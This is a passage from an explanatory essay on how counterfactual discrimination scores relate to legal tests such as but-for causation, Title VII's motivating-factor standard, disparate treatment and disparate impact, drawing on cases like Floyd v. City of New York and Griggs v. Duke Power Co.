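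In *Floyd v. City of New York*, a case about police stopping and frisking people, the plaintiffs took the opposite approach and adjusted for more than they may have needed to. Besides crime, their expert's models included variables such as unemployment and vacant housing, although there was little evidence that the police considered these. After these adjustments, neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents still had more stops, and the plaintiffs won. Kohler-Hausmann notes that the same analysis might fail in a more segregated city, where few mostly Black neighbourhoods resemble mostly white ones. Adjusting for so many variables would then leave the court with no comparison, however the police behaved.

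### What the legal tests ask

American law often asks whether an outcome would have happened "but for" the protected attribute. In a 2020 decision that Mossé and colleagues quote, the US Supreme Court explained that this test "directs us to change one thing at a time". The discrimination score uses the same method. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann argue in *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court* that the test is inherently ambiguous. The same-sex marriage example shows that we must decide what the separate things are before we can change one at a time.

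The test also concerns a particular outcome, while the score is an average over similar people. Binkyte and colleagues list "preponderance of evidence" among the legal standards of proof, which means that a claim must be more likely true than not. The bounds for a rejected applicant from an earlier section show how far a score can fall short of this. If an applicant's chance is 25% as an Asian American and 36% as a white person, the probability that a rejected applicant of this kind would have been admitted as a white person is between

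(0.36 − 0.25)/0.75 = 15% and 0.36/0.75 = 48%

Taken at face value, these figures show a clear difference in treatment, but they don't show that any particular rejected applicant would probably have been admitted. With the 95% chance for an applicant treated as African American, the lower bound is 93%. Kohler-Hausmann argues that even if the Harvard figures are all correct, they don't settle the moral question of whether the difference is wrongful discrimination.

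The British *Sex Discrimination Act 1975* used a similar comparison. Its words "would treat" allowed a woman to be compared with a hypothetical man, and its reference to "relevant" circumstances left the court to decide what to hold fixed.

Title VII, the American law against employment discrimination, has other tests besides but-for causation. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point to a provision under which it is enough that sex or race was a "motivating factor", even if other factors played a part. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant because she is a woman and because she lacks a licence it requires of everyone. A man without the licence would also have been rejected, so her score is zero, yet her sex was one of the employer's reasons. In some cases, once a plaintiff has shown that race was part of the motive, the defendant must show that the result would have been the same without it. A score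 near zero could help the defendant at that stage, but it wouldn't disprove the motive.

Disparate treatment is the American term for treating people differently because of a protected attribute. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, researchers commonly equate it with the effect of perceived race. On that definition the score measures disparate treatment directly, but it doesn't measure the intent required for an equal protection claim under the US Constitution. The plaintiff must show that officials acted at least partly "because of" a policy's harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. An official who unknowingly reads the same file less favourably when the applicant is Black has no such purpose, yet produces a positive score. The score can also be zero when the purpose is present, for example if an official chooses certain zip codes in order to exclude Black residents and the rule treats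 everyone within a zip code alike.

Disparate-impact law deals with indirect discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the employer required a high school diploma, which disadvantaged applicants of some races, and the court found that the company's business needs did not justify the requirement. In Traag and Waltman's terms, the company had a diploma bias that produced a racial disparity. If the company applied the rule equally to everyone, the discrimination score with the diploma held fixed would be zero. The relevant evidence therefore concerns the effect of race through the diploma and whether the job requires one.

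The choice of variables therefore matters most when a plaintiff can't rely on disparate impact. Someone challenging a biased personal rating would have to show that the rating was itself disparate treatment, because a score that holds it fixed would favour the university. If an employer applied a diploma requirement equally and without a discriminatory purpose, a plaintiff challenging it would have no direct effect to show.
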